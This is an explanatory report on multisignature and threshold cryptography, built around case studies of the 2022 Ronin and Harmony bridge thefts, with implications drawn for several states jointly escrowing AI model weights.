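# Multisignature bridge thefts and permanently frozen funds, and what they imply for jointly held AI weights

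## How several keyholders share control of one asset

Multisignature control prevents any one person from moving a digital asset alone. Several people or organisations each hold a secret key, and a fixed number of them must approve before the asset can be moved. Cryptocurrency projects use it to protect pooled funds, and it has failed them in two opposite ways. In 2022, thieves obtained enough keys to approve their own withdrawals from Ronin and Harmony, two services that move money between blockchains. In 2017, users of Parity wallets permanently lost access to their funds, although nobody had stolen a key. Some writers on AI governance now propose a similar arrangement for an advanced AI model, whose encrypted parameters several states would hold jointly. Cryptocurrency provides a public record of how such arrangements fail when a lot of money depends on them.

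### Keys and signatures

A blockchain is a ledger of who owns what, and many computers keep identical copies of it. Owners authorize payments with a private key rather than by proving their identity. The private key is a secret number far too large to guess, and software computes from it a public key that anyone may see. To make a payment, the owner runs a signing algorithm on the payment order and the private key. This produces a digital signature, a number that fits only that order and that key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one digit of the amount has been changed. Related algorithms use the same kind of key pair to keep files secret. Anyone can encrypt a file with the public key, but decrypting it requires the private key.

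On the ledger, whoever knows the private key is the owner. A thief can copy the key without removing the original, so the owner may notice nothing until the money moves. An owner who loses the only copy can't ask a bank for a new one. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), the US standards agency's request for designs, calls a party that holds a key alone a "system-failure point for confidentiality, integrity and availability". Availability is easy to overlook until it is lost, and means that the right people can still use the key when they need it.

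An m-of-n multisignature arrangement spreads the risk of theft or loss across n keys, any m of which (the threshold) are enough to act. In a 2-of-3 arrangement, a thief who steals one key cannot take the money, and if one key is lost, the keyholders can still act with the other two.

### Separate keys, or one key in pieces

Engineers build shared control in several ways, and the differences matter later, because the thing that leaves the vault differs too.

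In cryptocurrency, each holder usually has a complete private key. The funds sit in a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that holds money and releases it by fixed rules. The contract contains a list of n public keys and the number m. To make a payment, the holders each sign the same order, without bringing their private keys together, and one of them submits the signatures. The contract checks the signatures against the list and pays out if at least m of them match different keys. *draft-hallambaker-threshold-sigs*, a draft technical specification for the internet, notes that using several signatures gives whoever checks them more information, but the rule for accepting them has to be stored outside the signatures. On a blockchain, that rule is in the contract, so a faulty contract can defeat the protection even if every key is secure.

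The alternative is to have only one key and give each holder a piece of it, called a key share. Adi Shamir published the standard way of doing this in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of five people should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random line with height 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each person one point on it. The heights at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 10, 13, 16, 19 and 22. Any two people can use their points to work out the line and find its height at x = 0. One person alone learns nothing, because every possible secret has a line that passes through that person's point. Real schemes work with remainders after division by a large prime, which makes that last statement exactly true. For a threshold of m people, the line is replaced by a curve of degree m − 1, which takes m points to determine.

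Splitting a key protects it while it lies in storage. The trouble comes when somebody wants to use it. Conventional algorithms need the whole key as input, as Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev (2019), in *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, point out, so the holders would have to put the pieces back together on some machine, and for that moment the machine is a single point of failure again. Threshold cryptography removes the moment. Each holder runs a calculation on their own share, and the group combines the results without ever combining the shares. This works because of how many of these algorithms use the key. Often the central step is to raise some number c to the power of the private key k. If k is the sum of two shares, k₁ + k₂, then

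$$c^{k} = c^{k_1} \cdot c^{k_2}$$

and two people can each compute one factor in their own office and multiply the answers. Versions in which any m of n holders suffice multiply each share by a suitable constant first, but the principle is the same.

When keyholders share a split signing key, they jointly produce one ordinary signature. NIST, the standards agency, wants software that checks conventional signatures to accept jointly made ones without modification. This compatibility lets the scheme work on any blockchain without a special contract. However, observers cannot tell from the signature whether nine organisations took part or one machine did all the work.

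When the split key is a decryption key, the holders use it to decrypt a file, and whoever receives the decrypted file can copy it. When holders authorise a payment instead, a contract carries it out under its own rules. For large files, engineers normally encrypt the data with a short key made for the purpose and have the group guard that key. Weight escrow for AI models would use a split decryption key of this sort.

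Unlike the pieces of a secret that has simply been cut up and locked away, shares can be replaced without changing the key. Brandão and colleagues describe a technique in which the holders periodically swap their shares for new ones that encode the same key. A thief who steals two shares before a swap and three after it has three useful shares instead of five, provided the honest holders erased their old ones. Holders of separate keys can get the same effect by approving a new list of keys in the contract.

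### What a bridge does, and why it fills up with money

Most of the large thefts of shared keys happened at bridges. A bridge is a service that locks an asset on one blockchain and issues a matching token on another. Bridges exist because a coin cannot leave the ledger that records it. *Hedge Funds on a Swamp* (Azad, Xu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the process with a user called Alice.

Alice has 10 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and wants to spend it on a second blockchain where fees are lower. She sends the ether to the bridge's contract on Ethereum, which locks it. Computers that belong to neither blockchain watch the contract. Once Ethereum has confirmed the deposit, they message a partner contract on the second blockchain, and that contract creates 10 tokens, less a fee, for Alice. Each token is in effect a claim on one locked ether. She can spend or sell the tokens.

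To redeem the tokens for ether, Alice, or whoever owns them by then, returns them to the contract on the second blockchain, which destroys them. The watching computers report this to the contract on Ethereum, which releases the ether.

A bridge's weak point is the report that tokens were destroyed on the other blockchain. *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026) explains that one blockchain cannot read another, so it must trust someone to tell it what happened there. Many bridges trust a group of validators, computers that each hold one of the keys that approve withdrawals, under an m-of-n rule. The contract on Ethereum checks their signatures but cannot check whether any tokens were destroyed. A person with m validator keys can therefore sign a false report and collect real ether for it. Ronin's contract required five of nine signatures, and the thief had five keys.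 Azad and colleagues describe bridges that use mathematical proofs of the other blockchain's records instead of outside validators, but these have higher fees and need a program running on every blockchain the bridge connects.

Alice's ether has to stay locked for as long as anyone holds the tokens that represent it. The same is true of every other customer's deposit, so the vault contains everything that has not yet been withdrawn, and a popular bridge inevitably holds a lot of money. In *SoK*, Notland, Li and colleagues (2024) examined 60 bridges and 34 attacks from 2021 to 2023, and found that attackers took the most value from vaults like this one, even when the weakness they used was elsewhere in the bridge. Azad and colleagues put traffic across bridges at more than $24 billion a month, with billions locked up at any time. A theft also harms people on the other blockchain, who are left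 with claims on an empty vault.

Ahmadvand and colleagues, who work at a foundation behind one such blockchain, counted 72 bridge hacks between June 2021 and July 2026, with reported losses of $3.52 billion. In 11 of them, the attackers obtained enough signers' keys to approve a release. Those 11 cost about $1.1 billion, more than any other kind of failure in which the bridge's code worked as written.

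### Too many keys stolen, too many keys lost

Every m-of-n arrangement can fail in two ways. Thieves can take control of the asset if they obtain m keys. The owners can lose n − m keys and still act, because m remain, but losing one more causes a loss of quorum, in which nobody can act, however honest and willing the remaining holders are.

| Arrangement | Keys a thief needs | Missing keys that lock the owners out |
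|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 4 |
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 5 |
| 8-of-9 | 8 | 2 |

The two numbers in each row always add up to n + 1, so raising the threshold by one means a thief needs one more key, but it also means one fewer lost key is enough to lock everyone out. Adding keyholders can raise both numbers, though each new holder is another person who might lose a key or have it stolen. Brandão and colleagues wrote partly to correct the belief that "a higher threshold directly means higher security", and the bottom row shows why that belief is wrong.

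How likely either failure is depends on the individual keys. Suppose thieves manage to steal each key with probability p over some period, and that each theft is independent of the others. The chance that they end up with at least m of the n keys is

$$P = \sum_{k=m}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that the thieves get exactly k keys. The factor p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) is the probability that they get one particular set of k keys and miss the rest, and the binomial coefficient is the number of such sets.

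If p = 5% in a 5-of-9 scheme, the probability that exactly five keys are stolen is 126 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95⁴, or about 0.0000321, where 126 is the number of ways to choose five keys from nine. The probability that six to nine are stolen adds roughly another 0.0000011. The total is about 0.003%, or one in 30,000. A single key under the same conditions has a one in 20 chance of being stolen, so the 5-of-9 scheme looks some 1,500 times safer.

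The formula also gives the chance of a lockout, with n − m + 1 in place of m and the probability of losing a key in place of p. At 5% per key, a 5-of-9 arrangement has a 0.003% chance of lockout, the same as its chance of theft. With 8-of-9, thieves would succeed about once in three billion tries, but the owners would have a 7% chance of locking themselves out, which is worse than the 5% risk that one careless person runs with one key. A 2-of-5 arrangement has a 2.3% chance of theft and almost no chance of lockout. But if the keys are kept so poorly that each has more than about a 13% chance of being stolen, thieves are more likely to get two keys out of five than to get the only key of a single owner. Brandão and colleagues warn more generally that with a low threshold, the extra targets can outweigh the benefit of sharing, even when the keys have nothing in common.

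This arithmetic assumes that key thefts are independent, and the result depends almost entirely on that assumption. Multiplying 0.05 by itself five times makes sense only if stealing one key doesn't make the next easier to steal. If one break-in with a 5% chance of success yields five keys at once, the true risk is at least 5%, not one in 30,000. The value of p is also a guess, and it presumably rises with the amount in the vault, since a richer target justifies more effort.

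### Weight escrow

An AI model's weights are the numbers produced by training, and anyone with the file that contains them and enough computing power can run the model. Weight escrow means encrypting the weights so that an agreed number (m) of keyholders, here states, can release them. Each state would hold one share of the decryption key. Copies of the encrypted file could sit in several countries, because nobody can read it without m shares. The appeal is clearest for a state that can now reach the best models only through American companies. In the summer of 2026 the US government blocked allies from using Anthropic's most powerful models, and according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access even after it lifted the controls. Henna Virkkunen, the EU official in charge of technological sovereignty, called the cutoff "another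 wake-up call" for Europe, as reported in Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*. Lawfare has observed that the White House's science office has not guaranteed partners uninterrupted access. If a government had its own copy of the file and its own key share, an order from Washington could not cut off its access as long as m − 1 other holders were willing to help it.

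The closest thing to a worked-out proposal for jointly held AI weights is one item in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note presented as work in progress. It imagines nine founding states building AI that can do essentially all economically useful work. The project would encrypt the weights and distribute "parts" among the founders, and decryption would need the agreement of two-thirds of them, "if technically feasible". The note does not specify whether the parts are pieces of the weights or of the key. Either way the rule amounts to 6-of-9, so any six governments could decrypt the weights, and the refusal or disappearance of any four would prevent it. The stated purpose is to stop the United States from seizing the project's data centres and running the model alone. A high threshold helps against seizure, but a state afraid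 of losing access would want a low one.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers another response to the fear of being cut off, using AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that enforces agreed rules. It suggests that a leading state could irrevocably place its model on other states' chips, where the recipients could use it privately but not extract the weights. The chips could also refuse to run a new model until its owner has shared it, but Aarne and Petrie think this would be hard to do without a trusted third party acting as an escrow provider. Key shares can give that role to a group, which must then keep at least m shares usable and fewer than m within any one thief's reach.

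## The Ronin theft of 2022: five of nine keys within one company's reach

Ronin is the blockchain behind Axie Infinity, an online game in which players buy, breed and battle cartoon creatures. Sky Mavis, the Vietnamese company that makes the game, launched Ronin in early 2021 because transactions on Ethereum were slow and expensive. The game grew fast and had 2.7 million daily users that November, according to The Block's *How a fake job offer took down the world’s most popular crypto* (2022). More than half of the players lived in the Philippines, according to White's *The Axie Infinity hack, what happened* (2022), and some of them played as a job.

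Players brought ether into the game over a bridge, and their deposits accumulated in the bridge's vault on Ethereum. The vault held nearly $3.6 billion just before the theft, according to an estimate in *DeFi targeted by State Sponsored Adversaries* (2022), an analysis by Forta, a network that monitors blockchains for suspicious transactions.

The vault's contract released money once any five of the nine validators signed. Sky Mavis ran four of them, and the Axie DAO, a community-run organisation that supports the game, ran another. (A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, usually governs itself by online votes.) In Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the notice that announced the theft, Sky Mavis said it chose five because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network or getting stuck while they caught up, and it wanted a rule that would still work when a few were unavailable.

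### A permission that nobody withdrew

In November 2021 the game had more traffic than Sky Mavis could comfortably handle. The company offered transactions free of blockchain fees, known as gas, through what it called a gas-free RPC node. An RPC node is a server that takes requests from other programs. Sky Mavis asked the Axie DAO to help distribute these transactions, and the DAO put the company on an allowlist that let it sign various transactions on the DAO's behalf. The practice ended in December, but Sky Mavis remained on the allowlist.

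Further down, the alert instead describes the leftover entry as the DAO validator's own network address. In both versions, anyone inside Sky Mavis's systems could still get the DAO's signature three months later.

In April, Sky Mavis published a postmortem, Ronin's *Back to Building*, which attributes the breach to spear phishing, meaning deception tailored to a particular person. Attackers were constantly trying it on the company's employees, and it worked on one of them. The intruder used that employee's access to get through the company's internal systems to its four validators. Sky Mavis did not describe the trick, but said the employee no longer worked there.

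The Block published a more detailed account, citing two anonymous people with direct knowledge of the matter. They said recruiters for a fake company had approached Sky Mavis staff, through LinkedIn according to one of them. A senior engineer went through several rounds of interviews and received a very generous offer as a PDF. Downloading the file let spyware into the company's systems. Sky Mavis declined to comment. The account fits other reports from the time. CISA's *TraderTraitor*, a US government advisory from April 2022, warned of North Korean spear phishing against blockchain companies. On the day The Block's story appeared, the security firm ESET reported that North Korean hackers had posed as recruiters to aerospace and defence contractors, though it did not connect this with Sky Mavis. The fake job offer is probable but unconfirmed, and in either case the attackers got in by deceiving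 one employee.

Four signatures were one too few. The intruder used the gas-free server to get the fifth from the DAO's validator.

The attacker may never have had the DAO's key. Sky Mavis wrote that the attacker controlled five private keys, but it also described the fifth as a signature obtained through a server. If the second description is accurate, the DAO's key may never have left its machine. In that case, a tamper-proof device that made the key impossible to copy would not have helped, because the machine was signing on request and the contract counts signatures without checking who requested them.

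### Two withdrawals

On 23 March 2022 the thief withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token worth one dollar, in two transactions. Both withdrawals had signed approvals, although nobody had returned the corresponding tokens on the Ronin side.

The contract checked the approvals, found five valid signatures on each, and paid out, as its programmers had written it to do. Ahmadvand and colleagues classify bridge thefts by whether the code worked as intended, and they use Ronin as an example where it did. Their contrasting example is Wormhole, where the signers kept every key safe but a bug in the signature check let an attacker create tokens without valid signatures. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) also finds no weakness in Ronin's cryptography and points instead to the concentration of operational authority over signing.

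Published accounts agree on what the thief took, but their figures for the loss differ by some $85 million because the price of ether changed. l33tdawg (2022), in *North Korea's Lazarus Group Was Behind $540 Million Ronin Theft*, reposted an analysis by the tracing firm Elliptic that valued the haul at $540 million at the time of the theft. White, writing a week after the theft, put it at more than $625 million at that day's prices. The USDC portion did not change in value, so the two totals imply that ether rose by roughly a sixth, from about $2,960 to about $3,450. The lower figure is the better measure of what was stolen on 23 March, and the higher one is closer to what Sky Mavis would have had to pay to replace it at the end of the month. Forta's total of about $986 million also counts the fall in the market value of the game's own tokens, a loss that did not go to the thief.

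The loss could have been far larger, because the vault also held a large stock of AXS, one of the game's tokens. Nothing in the bridge's defences would have stopped the thief from withdrawing it with the same five signatures. Forta puts the potential damage at almost $3 billion. It suggests that the thief either overlooked the tokens or realised that the market had too few buyers to absorb them.

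Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, on 29 March, when a customer reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether, most likely because the vault no longer held that much. Sky Mavis's chief operating officer told Fortune (2022) that the thief had taken all the ether and USDC from the bridge, which he called "the bank for the Ronin Network". According to Forta, customers had deposited several thousand more ether during those six days, and the thief could presumably have taken that too. White found the delay so hard to believe that she considered whether Sky Mavis had known and kept quiet, and she concluded that neither explanation reflected well on the company.

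### Four keys, a stale permission and no alarm

Ronin was vulnerable because four of its nine validator keys sat in one company's systems, where one intrusion could reach them all. Nine keys held by separate organisations would have been a serious obstacle. Two days after the theft was discovered, Sky Mavis instead blamed the small number of validators. CSA's *Linked By An Unstable Bridge* (2022), a bulletin from Singapore's cyber security agency, took up the point and compared Ronin's nine validators with Ethereum's 300,000.

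The illustration in the previous section shows how much this matters. If each of nine keys has an independent 5% chance of theft, a thief gets five of them about once in 30,000 tries. Now put four of the keys in one company that has a 5% chance of a break-in, and give the other five to separate operators with a 5% chance each. A thief who breaks into the company needs only one more key, and has a 23% chance of getting at least one from the other five operators. The overall risk is then about 1.1%, or one in 90. Add a standing permission that lets the company obtain one of those five signatures, and the break-in alone is enough. The risk rises to one in 20, no better than a single key in the hands of a single owner, although the contract still demands five signatures out of nine. (How to count independent parties in general is a matter for a later section.)

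The leftover permission was dangerous for two reasons, neither of which depends on blockchains. It had no end date, so someone had to remember to close it after the traffic that prompted it had stopped being a problem. It was also too broad. The DAO had lent its signature to help with free transactions in a busy month, but the same route produced a signature on withdrawals worth half a billion dollars. If the DAO's validator had accepted only the kind of transaction it had agreed to help with, the thief's request would have failed even with the permission still open.

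Anyone could read the rules of the contract on Ethereum, but outsiders couldn't see the allowlist, which was a setting on a server. Forta noted that the signing activity on Ronin's side was hidden, that the validators' software was not public, and that outsiders could not run a validator themselves to see how it behaved. A careful depositor who checked the threshold would have found five of nine and had no reason to suspect that one company could reach all five. Replacing the DAO's key from time to time, the usual precaution against unnoticed theft, would probably not have helped, because the permission was tied to the requester and the server would have signed with the new key.

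The DAO left the permission open even though its own money was at risk. According to Ronin's announcement of the bridge's reopening, 56,000 of the stolen ether, nearly a third, belonged to the DAO's treasury.

As for the delay, Sky Mavis admitted in the postmortem that it had no proper system for tracking large outflows. The information needed to detect the theft was public. The contract on Ethereum cannot read Ronin's ledger, but an outside observer can read both ledgers and check whether each payout has a matching return of tokens on Ronin. Forta says that its network raised two alerts on 23 March, one at 13:46 UTC for an unusually high fee and another a few minutes later for the size of the transfers. Forta made this claim after the event, while promoting its own product, and conceded that such alerts are fairly noisy. Later academic tests are better evidence. *Count of Monte Crypto* (2024)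 describes an accounting check that was run on more than three million Ronin bridge transactions and flagged both of the thief's. *XChainWatcher* (Augusto, 2024) presents another monitor, with data on $3.7 billion of Ronin transfers, and Azad and colleagues credit it with reconstructing the attack.

An alarm would not have prevented the theft, though. The thief needed only two transactions, so even a perfect, constantly watched monitor could have stopped at most the second. An alarm could still have protected what remained. Administrators' accounts could pause the bridge, but for six days nobody used them to do so because nobody knew there was a reason to. A pause would have stopped the thief from returning for the AXS and customers from depositing more ether in an insecure vault. Six days' warning might also have helped investigators, but perhaps less than one would expect. Most of the money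 was still in the thief's publicly visible account when Sky Mavis announced the theft, and the company could not take it back.

Either of the other two corrections would have stopped the thief, who needed five signatures. Revoking the permission in December would have left a thief who controlled everything at Sky Mavis with four, and keeping only one validator there would have left the thief with two, even with the permission still open.

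### The Lazarus Group

On 14 April 2022 the FBI attributed the theft to "Lazarus Group and APT38, cyber actors associated with the DPRK" (North Korea), in a statement reported by UPI (2022). The same day the US Treasury sanctioned the Ethereum address that had received the money and, The Record reported, listed Lazarus as its owner.

The Lazarus Group is a name the security industry uses for hackers who work for the North Korean state. The U.S. Department of Justice uses it, along with APT38, for units of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the country's military intelligence agency. The department has indicted three men as members. The U.S. Treasury sanctioned the group in 2019. When it announced further sanctions after the Ronin theft, it described cyber theft as a way for North Korea to fund its missile and nuclear programmes.

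Investigators could follow the money because every transfer is on a public ledger. To break the trail, Lazarus used mixers, services that pool many people's coins before paying them out, which makes it hard to match deposits with withdrawals. The Treasury traced $20.5 million of the Ronin money through a mixer called Blender. It later said that more than $455 million had gone through another, Tornado Cash (U.S. Treasury, 2023). The attribution to Lazarus comes mainly from the US government, but *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* reports that independent tracing supports it, and Sky Mavis accepted it.

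Ronin is still one of the group's largest thefts, though no longer the largest. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* counts about $12.8 billion in cryptocurrency stolen by North Korean hackers since 2017, including $7.4 billion in 2026. Five thefts, including Ronin, account for $9.1 billion of the total. In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* (Sabin, 2026) reports that most of it left in as little as 20 minutes, and that Binance believes the hackers first got in through one engineer's laptop, alongside other points of breach. *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the FBI has since formally accused TraderTraitor, a group linked to Lazarus. TraderTraitor also stole $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025.

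So four and a half years after Ronin, with the whole industry warned, attackers could apparently still get in through one employee's computer. It is also a poor fit to assume that each keyholder has some fixed, modest chance of being robbed when an attacker can spend weeks on a single engineer, because Lazarus can choose the keyholder who controls the most keys and keep trying.

### Would the repairs have stopped it?

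On the day it announced the theft, Sky Mavis raised the threshold from five signatures to eight. That would have stopped this thief, who had five signatures and no evident way to get three more, though a threshold of six would have been enough. The higher threshold works only if the other validators are independent, since a company that ran eight of the nine could lose all eight in one break-in. For this reason, Ahmadvand and colleagues score the signers' independence separately in their scheme for rating bridges, which would give Ronin's old threshold a middling mark and the new one the highest. Requiring eight of nine also means that any two missing validators can block every withdrawal, which is awkward for a network that had chosen five because its machines kept going offline.

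Two days later the company replaced all four of its validators and moved its nodes to new infrastructure. This was necessary because an intruder who still had the old keys could have kept signing. But it would not have prevented the original theft, because new machines are open to the same deception if the same employees can reach them.

Sky Mavis also promised more validators. It had 11 by late April, aimed for 21 within three months, and talked of more than 100 in the long run. Adding validators helps if the threshold rises in proportion and Sky Mavis doesn't run the new ones. If five signatures still sufficed, the thief's five would have emptied the vault however many validators there were, and the extra validators would only have given the next thief more targets. When the bridge reopened in June 2022, the contract required signatures from 70% of the validators for small withdrawals and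 90% for those of $1 million or more. With 11 validators, that means at least eight signatures, three more than the thief had.

Revoking the DAO's old permission was the simplest fix and would have prevented the theft on its own, but neither Sky Mavis's alert nor its postmortem lists this among the steps taken. Somebody presumably did revoke it, but Sky Mavis says in the postmortem that adding validators fixed the vulnerability. Extra validators don't stop another temporary permission from becoming permanent, and the published plans include no rule that such permissions must expire. The closest measure is "zero trust", a security model in which every connection has to prove that it is authorised. Applied strictly, it might have caught a server that was still acting on a request from the previous autumn.

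Staff training and work-only devices, also on the list, make a break-in less likely, though it is unclear whether they would have protected this employee. Code audits would have missed the problem because the code worked as intended, but the review of the whole system that Sky Mavis also promised might have found the allowlist. Audits guard against faulty code, such as the 2024 upgrade that let money out of the bridge without any stolen keys. The company also created a group of "governors" to vote on changes to the validators, the threshold and the contract, none of which the thief had changed.

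As a further defence, the reopened bridge required human approval and a seven-day review for any withdrawal of $10 million or more, even one with enough signatures. Both of the thief's withdrawals were above $10 million, so under this rule somebody would have had to look at them before any money left, and would have had a week to notice that nobody had returned the matching tokens.

Smaller withdrawals had a limit of $50 million a day, which reset at midnight UTC. If a thief with enough signatures had taken just under $10 million at a time and gone unnoticed from 23 to 29 March, they could have used seven daily allowances and left with $350 million, about two-thirds of what Ronin actually lost. An administrator could also reset the limit early, so a thief who also captured that account could have moved faster. Ahmadvand and colleagues calculate that Ronin would have lost only $1.04 million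 under much stricter limits, if $1 million could leave at once, the allowance refilled at $1 million a day, and somebody stopped the bridge within an hour. By the same formula, the loss would have been about $7 million even with Ronin's six-day delay. But under those limits, the customer who wanted 5,000 ether, then worth around $17 million, would have waited more than two weeks to withdraw it.

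## The Harmony theft of 2022: two keys were enough

Three months after the Ronin theft, a thief used stolen keys to take about $100 million from Horizon, a bridge run by the American startup Harmony. Horizon connected the company's blockchain, also called Harmony, to Ethereum and to BNB Chain, a blockchain associated with the exchange Binance. On the Ethereum side, several contracts held customers' deposits, one for ether and the others for other tokens. A single multisignature contract controlled them all, and any two of its keyholders (called "owners" in its code) could order a payment.

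A threshold of two offered little protection even in theory. If each of four keys had an independent 5% chance of being stolen, thieves would get at least two about 1.4% of the time, so the bridge would be less than four times as safe as a single key.

### Two of four or two of five?

Most accounts say that Horizon had five keys. Azad and colleagues, the security firm Halborn, and *A Review of Cross-Chain Bridge Hacks in 2023* (Belenkov, Callens and colleagues, 2023) all describe the arrangement as two of five. The best support for five keys is *Harmony Bridge Hacked for $100M due to Suspected Private Key Compromise* (2022), published the day after the theft, in which Beosin, another security firm, reports querying the contract and finding five owners.

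The evidence for four keys is stronger because it comes from before the theft. Ahmadvand and colleagues read the contract as it stood at an earlier block of the Ethereum ledger and found that it required two of four keys. Anyone with the ledger's full history can repeat the check. A developer known as Ape Dev had reported the same numbers on 1 April 2022 and given the contract's address, which matches the one in Beosin's analysis and the one Ahmadvand and colleagues checked. Kharif and Shukla (2022) report in *Hackers just stole $100 million in crypto from Harmony’s Horizon bridge* that the head of PeckShield, a security firm Harmony had contacted for help, also said two of four.

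Beosin may well have been right about the contract it saw. It also reports that Harmony raised the number of required approvals from two to four after the theft, and Harmony could have added a fifth owner at the same time. If so, later writers combined the old threshold with the new number of owners. This is a guess, because Beosin does not say when the fifth owner joined. The thief needed two keys whether there were four owners or five.

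### Encrypted keys on working servers

Harmony stored the keys itself. In a statement quoted by Security Affairs, the company said it had encrypted them twice, with a passphrase and with a key management service, which guards encryption keys and uses them on behalf of approved programs. It also said no single machine had access to more than one key in readable form. Even so, the attacker "was able to access and decrypt a number of these keys".

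Encryption protects a stored key, so somebody who steals a disk or a backup copy gets nothing usable. But a validator has to approve withdrawals at any hour, and nobody wants to type in a passphrase for each one, so the signing server needs access to the passphrase and permission to call the key management service. An intruder who controls that server can usually use both, and the intruder's requests to the service look like any others from an approved machine. Harmony's statement does not explain how the attacker decrypted the keys, but this is the obvious route.

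Rekt's *Harmony Bridge*, an anonymous account of the theft, mentions speculation that the keys were stored unencrypted on the servers. Harmony's statement contradicts this, but encryption offers little protection against an intruder who has taken over a server that can decrypt its own key.

Keeping the keys on separate machines should have been the better protection, because if no machine could read two keys, the thief had to break into two machines or find something that gave access to both. Four days after the theft, Ducklin (2022), in *Harmony blockchain loses nearly $100M due to hacked private keys*, pointed out that Harmony had not said whether both keys were compromised for the same reason. He compared the danger to protecting a laptop with a password and a code from a phone, then writing the password and the secret used to generate the codes on a label under the laptop.

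Harmony later published a post-mortem that suggests a common cause, and *Kill Chain* (Howard, 2026) goes through it step by step. According to Harmony, server logs showed the attackers studying the bridge from 2 June 2022. On 17 June they tricked at least one developer into installing malicious software on a laptop, which may have let them read staff chats about how to operate the bridge. Harmony also believes they exploited a flaw in a software package to learn the addresses of all the servers in its private cloud. They then gained hidden access to one or more of those servers.

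Howard stresses that Harmony is the only source for this sequence, and that the company was partly guessing. The tracing firm Elliptic also thought the thieves had probably deceived Harmony's staff, as IT Security Guru (2022) reported, but this is weak confirmation because one of Elliptic's reasons was that the suspected group often works that way. If Harmony's account is right, deceiving one developer led to two keys, much as deceiving one employee at Sky Mavis had led to four.

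### From proposal to payout

CertiK's *Harmony Incident Analysis* traces the thief's first withdrawal, at 11:06 UTC on 23 June 2022. The thief used one owner's key to submit a proposal to send 13,100 ether to the thief's address. The contract numbered the proposal 21106 and counted the submission as one approval. The thief then used a second owner's key to confirm the proposal. That made two approvals, so the contract ordered the vault holding the ether to release it, and the thief received ether worth about $15 million.

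The thief repeated the procedure with the other vaults, taking dollar-pegged tokens, tokens that represent bitcoin, and several smaller currencies. CertiK counted 12 attack transactions, the smallest worth about $49,000 and the largest more than $41 million. *Count of Monte Crypto* gives 15, probably because it includes BNB Chain, where the thief also drained part of the bridge. CertiK puts the loss at about $97 million, and Beosin, which includes BNB Chain, puts it at $100.4 million. Howard puts the number of affected wallets at about 64,000. In January 2023 the FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, the North Korean hackers it had blamed for the Ronin theft, according to Reuters' *FBI says N. Korea-related hacker group behind U.S. crypto firm heist* (2023).

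By late June, the Horizon bridge probably held much less than the $330 million or so that CertiK says it held before the theft. That figure would mean that the thief left more than two-thirds of the funds behind. Ape Dev had given the same figure in April, and the market had since slumped. Kharif and Shukla report that the value locked in bridges connected to Ethereum had fallen by 60% in the previous 30 days alone.

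Harmony announced the theft and stopped the bridge more than 14 hours after the first payout, according to Rekt. Sky Mavis had taken six days, but Harmony's response still came after the money was gone. An automatic alarm might have achieved more here than at Ronin, where the thief needed only two transactions. The first Harmony withdrawal took only about 15% of the total, so stopping the bridge then could have saved most of the rest, depending on how quickly the other withdrawals followed. *Count of Monte Crypto* tested an accounting check on more than 336,000 Harmony bridge transactions, and it flagged all 15 attack transactions. It also flagged 43 others, which is few enough for a person to review but would be disruptive if every alert shut the bridge.

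### A threshold that anyone could read

An outsider, Ape Dev, had warned about the threshold, as several news reports noted. CryptoSlate's *Harmony Protocol’s Horizon bridge exploited, $100M stolen* (2022) reproduces the warning, posted on 1 April, three days after Sky Mavis disclosed the Ronin theft and almost twelve weeks before the Harmony theft. Ape Dev wrote that any two of the four owners could approve an arbitrary transaction, such as one to "drain the $330m". In another message, quoted in The Defiant's *Harmony Hit by $100M Hack in Latest Exploit of Cross-Chain Bridges*, Ape Dev predicted "another 9 figure hack" if two signers were compromised.

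Ape Dev didn't know how a thief would get the keys, but asked sensible questions. The Record's *FBI investigating $100 million theft from blockchain company Harmony* (2022) includes one about whether Harmony kept the keys in hardware security modules, devices that sign internally and never release the key. As at Ronin, though, an intruder who could get signatures from the server might not have needed to copy a key. Ape Dev also asked whether anyone had audited the validators' software, since PeckShield's audit of the bridge did not appear to cover it. The reading by Ahmadvand and colleagues shows that, despite the warning, Harmony had not raised the threshold before the theft.

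Anyone could look up Harmony's threshold of two before depositing money, but the DAO's leftover permission did not show in Ronin's contract, so no outsider could have given Sky Mavis the same warning with the same confidence. The rating scheme of Ahmadvand and colleagues gives the lowest mark to any threshold of half the keys or fewer, such as two of four, and that mark reduces the whole bridge to the lowest score. Someone applying that rule in April 2022 would have given Horizon the lowest score without knowing anything about its servers. For Ronin, Ahmadvand and colleagues cite Sky Mavis's own postmortem, which came out after the theft.

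A low threshold is also easier to correct when it is public. Anyone can object to it, the operator can raise it with one transaction, and critics can check that the new threshold is in force. If the effective threshold is lower than the stated one, the operator may not know that anything needs correcting, and outsiders have to trust the operator's claim to have fixed it.

Thieves can also read a public contract, and CertiK told The Record that needing only two signatures "naturally makes an enticing target for a hacker". Publication protects only the customers who read the contract, and most depositors presumably never did. Those who did could not easily check the rest of its rules. According to Ape Dev, nobody had verified its source code on Etherscan, the website where people usually inspect Ethereum contracts. The code seemed to be on GitHub, where programmers share software, but it was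 a modified version of an older multisignature contract, and the changes were not clearly documented.

Harmony's arrangement also had a hidden weakness. The contract listed the owners' addresses, but it could not show that Harmony stored the keys to them. A depositor could tell that a thief needed two keys, but not whether one break-in would yield both, because that depended on how Harmony ran its servers.

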